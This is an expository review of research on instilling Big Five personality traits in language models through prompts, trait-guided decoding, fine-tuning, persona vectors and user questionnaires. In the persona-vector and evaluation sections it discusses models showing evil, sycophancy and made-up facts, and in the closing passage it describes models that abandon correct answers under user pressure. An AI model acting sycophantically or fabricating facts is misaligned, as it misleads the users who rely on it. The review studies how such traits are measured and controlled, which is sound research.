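The portrait made the most difference for neuroticism, where the score fell slightly when the prompt only named the trait. For conscientiousness and extraversion, naming the trait worked just as well as the portrait. The portrait's exact wording also affected the score. Across GPT-4's paraphrases of the openness portrait, scores ranged from 3.67 to 4.25, and the lowest was barely above the score without a prompt.

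The portraits also changed traits that the researchers had not targeted. In GPT-3.5, the portrait for extraversion raised extraversion by 0.58 points, but it also lowered neuroticism by 1.54 and raised conscientiousness by 0.71. The model seems to have taken on a generally more desirable character, not just a more outgoing one. Control was even less specific in Alpaca 7B, where the portrait for conscientiousness raised extraversion more than the portrait for extraversion did.

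Jiang and colleagues then checked the method on written scenarios. In one, a friend is late to a party where the model knows nobody. In another, a housemate has painted the model's room without asking. GPT-3.5 wrote what it would feel and do, and people recruited online judged whether each reply showed more or less of the trait than a reply written without a personality prompt. The judgements matched the intended direction 78 per cent of the time for replies prompted with the portraits and 68 per cent for those prompted with the searched words, with 50 people judging each set. Guessing would have matched 50 per cent of the time.

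The portraits worked best for extraversion (90 per cent for high and 92 for low) and failed for low conscientiousness (45 per cent). In one published reply to a scenario about a possible gas leak, the supposedly careless character looks for the source, calls for help and warns colleagues. Safety training might make such a character hard to produce. The raters saw only one reply for each end of each trait, so these percentages describe ten particular texts, and other replies to the same prompts could have scored higher or lower.

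### Training on trait-labelled dialogue

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that many prompts describe human activities that mean little for a chatbot, such as being the life of the party. They wanted models to learn how people with different traits write, so they started with 846,304 Facebook posts and trait scores for the people who wrote them. For each trait, they trained a small Llama 3 model, called the expert, to complete posts in the style of high or low scorers.

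The expert then guided a larger Llama 3 model as it wrote replies in everyday conversations. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score. The researchers combined the two models' raw scores:

combined score = larger model's score + 0.5 × expert's score

Adding the two models' raw scores multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the larger model gives "party" and "book" equal probability, but the expert makes "party" four times as likely as "book". If the expert's scores have a weight of 0.5, the combination makes "party" 4^0.5 = 2 times as likely. The larger model keeps the reply coherent while the expert shifts its style.

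The researchers used this method to generate a high and a low reply for each of five traits in 10,000 situations, for a total of 100,000 replies. In one situation, a friend, Sharif, has helped someone out of trouble. The agreeable reply is full of gratitude, and the disagreeable one begins "Save it, Sharif." The dataset's link to real people is indirect, because GPT-3.5 wrote the original conversations and Llama models wrote the new replies.

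Two graduate students compared 200 of these guided replies with replies from a Llama model given only a trait prompt. They judged the guided replies more expressive of the trait in 50 per cent of cases and less expressive in 10 per cent, and the results for realism were similar.

The second measure was a classifier that the researchers trained on the Facebook posts. When the experts and GPT-4o mini had to continue a post from its first five words, the classifier detected the intended trait level in 80 per cent of the experts' posts and 59 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini reached 78.5 per cent when it could write a new post on the same topic.

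The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on unseen Facebook posts. Like Oberlander and Nowson's 93 per cent on weblogs, this is higher than random error in a questionnaire allows. Software had probably estimated the Facebook users' scores from their language, in which case the classifier had learned to imitate the software. On the student essays, whose labels come from questionnaires, versions of the classifier were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the essays were unsuitable for this kind of classifier, but the result also casts doubt on the classifier as a measure of personality.

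Finally, they trained Llama 3 70B on the new dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer one of two replies to the same message, one high in the trait and one low. The table compares these models with one that had only the trait's name and level in its prompt. The questionnaire scores are averages over the five traits, and the reasoning scores are averages over tests of social, mathematical, factual, commonsense and general reasoning.

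| | Big Five Inventory, high target | Big Five Inventory, low target | Reasoning, high neuroticism | Reasoning, low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 5.0 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

Training improved on prompting alone by at most 0.3 points on the questionnaire, and the trained models' prompts still named the trait and its level during the test. Training had larger side effects on reasoning. DPO for high neuroticism cut the model's mathematics score from 59.8 to 22.1, while supervised fine-tuning for the same trait left it at 59.4.

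Conscientious and agreeable models generally reasoned better than careless and disagreeable ones. Li and colleagues compare this with findings about people. But all the models with supervised fine-tuning beat the unmodified model on average, including the one trained to be careless, so some of the gain must come from the training itself, perhaps because it made the models answer in the expected format. A model told to be neurotic may also be playing someone who gets sums wrong, which would tell us little about how anxiety affects reasoning.

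### Adding a trait to the model's internal activity

A third approach changes the model's internal activity, the vectors it computes at each layer, while it writes. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in this activity that correspond to traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary words. From this, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The researchers collect the target model's replies under both and compute

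persona vector = average activity when the trait shows − average activity when it does not

While the model writes, they can then change its activity:

new activity = old activity + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait without changing anything, by measuring how far the activity points along the vector.

Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured these traits mainly by having a language model judge how strongly replies showed each one. After they fine-tuned the models on various datasets, the shift along a trait's vector correlated .76 to .97 with the judge's score for that trait. Shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated .34 to .86 with that score, so the vectors do not separate the traits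 cleanly.

Strong steering also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning lowered them less. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training was less likely to build it into the model's weights. The researchers removed the vector afterwards.

The textbook describes a successor that applies the method to the Big Five, with ten vectors, one for each end of each trait. Researchers can add these vectors together to set several traits at once. *PERSONA* (2026) also combines vectors to control personality while a model is in use. It uses a language model to plan conversations that take a character through several situations, at least one of them frustrating, so that the character's mood varies while its personality stays the same.

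Adding vectors gives independent control of traits only if the vectors are perpendicular. Suppose two vectors each have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is .4. Moving the activity 5 units along the first also moves it 5 × .4 = 2 units along the second. If a model has learned that agreeable characters are usually conscientious too, making it more agreeable may also make it seem more conscientious.

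### Asking people who have used the chatbot

Some developers set personality in a separate step, after a model has drafted the reply. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite a fictional Albert Einstein's last line so that he sounds, for example, "quite joyful" and "somewhat precise". The traits include vibrancy, which comes from research on chatbots rather than people.

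*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) combines human and machine traits. The model began with extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, humour, honesty, artificiality and serviceability (later renamed service orientation). To measure these traits, the researchers wrote a user questionnaire about the system's visible behaviour, with items such as "The system hardly varies its tone." They tested it in three experiments with 395 people. Each participant saw only one version of the chatbot, which avoids the contrast effect found in *M2D*. Every experiment included a version without a personality prompt.

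In the first experiment, 172 people asked GPT-4o for film recommendations. The researchers used Jiang and colleagues' prompting method to give it aggressive, affiliative (friendly) or self-defeating humour, or a serious manner. On a five-point scale, users rated the aggressive version 4.00 for aggressive humour, compared with 1.88 for the unprompted one. The other styles were harder to tell apart, and the self-defeating version scored at least as high on affiliative humour as the affiliative version. Aggressive humour reduced satisfaction from 3.68 to 2.77, about 1.1 standard deviations.

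In the second experiment, 88 people watched a scripted video of a chatbot handling a returned package. Poor service lowered every rating, but good service scored no higher than GPT-4o's normal replies. Because the replies were scripted, the experiment tests whether people notice the trait, not whether a developer can produce it in a live model.

The third experiment had 135 people consult GPT-4o mini about suspicious e-mails. A prompt telling the chatbot to seem highly artificial, with a sample message such as "Human recognised. Calculating answer", raised ratings of machine-likeness from 2.88 to 4.06. The prompt did not significantly change how monotonous the chatbot seemed, how users rated the experience or whether they followed its advice. A developer can therefore change how users perceive a chatbot without changing how they use it.

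Extraversion did not emerge as a separate factor in the users' ratings, and Dregger and colleagues argue that the trait suits machines poorly. But none of the experiments deliberately varied extraversion, so the versions may have differed too little for a separate factor to appear. The judges of PERSONAGE easily noticed the difference when the program varied extraversion.

The researchers also had users in the third experiment rate the chatbot on a short Big Five questionnaire designed for humans. Its alphas were .25 to .53, compared with .74 to .93 for six scales of the new questionnaire. The comparison favours the new scales somewhat, because the researchers used the same data to drop poorly fitting items from them. They call the evidence for their questionnaire initial. Only five dimensions appeared in both the first and third experiments: agreeableness, humour, artificiality, service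 orientation and, unexpectedly, Machiavellianism, which covers manipulation and control.

### When the prompt contains the answers

Li and colleagues also tried prompts made of keywords for each trait. With these prompts, Llama 3 70B averaged 5.0 on the Big Five Inventory for high targets and 1.0 for low ones, the ends of the scale. No trained model did as well. But many of the keywords also appear in the questionnaire, so a model could get the intended score just by matching words, as with Serapio-García and colleagues' adjectives. Li and colleagues therefore considered the test circular and left these prompts out of their main comparison.

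Removing the shared words solves only part of the problem. The prompt "You are a person with high extraversion" quotes no questionnaire item, but a model trained on text about the Big Five can still produce the answers expected of an extravert. The trained models in *BIG5-CHAT* were also given prompts that named the trait.

Tests of persona vectors can be circular in a less obvious way. In Chen and colleagues' method, the same trait description produces both the instructions used to find the vector and the judge's scoring rules. If the description of sycophancy mentions only flattery, the vector may control flattery and score well with the judge, while the model still gives in when users insist on a wrong answer.

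A better check uses judges who see only the model's behaviour and don't know which trait it is meant to show. The ratings of PERSONAGE and of Dregger and colleagues' chatbots come closest to this. Serapio-García and colleagues' analysis of posts with a separate trait-prediction program also avoids asking the model about itself. Even then, the model can repeat words from its prompt that are enough for a judge to identify the trait. In one of Jiang and colleagues' scenarios, the extraverted character says it would use its "outgoing personality" to meet people, and "outgoing" was one of the keywords.

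Ordinary tasks leave less room for such announcements. To test a prompt meant to make a chatbot agreeable, a developer could have people bring the chatbot a faulty spreadsheet or a complaint, ask how it treated them, and compare their ratings with those for an unprompted version. It would also help to include a measure that doesn't depend on ratings, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Judged by a questionnaire alone, Han and colleagues' persona prompts would have seemed successful, although the models gave in to users about as often as before.
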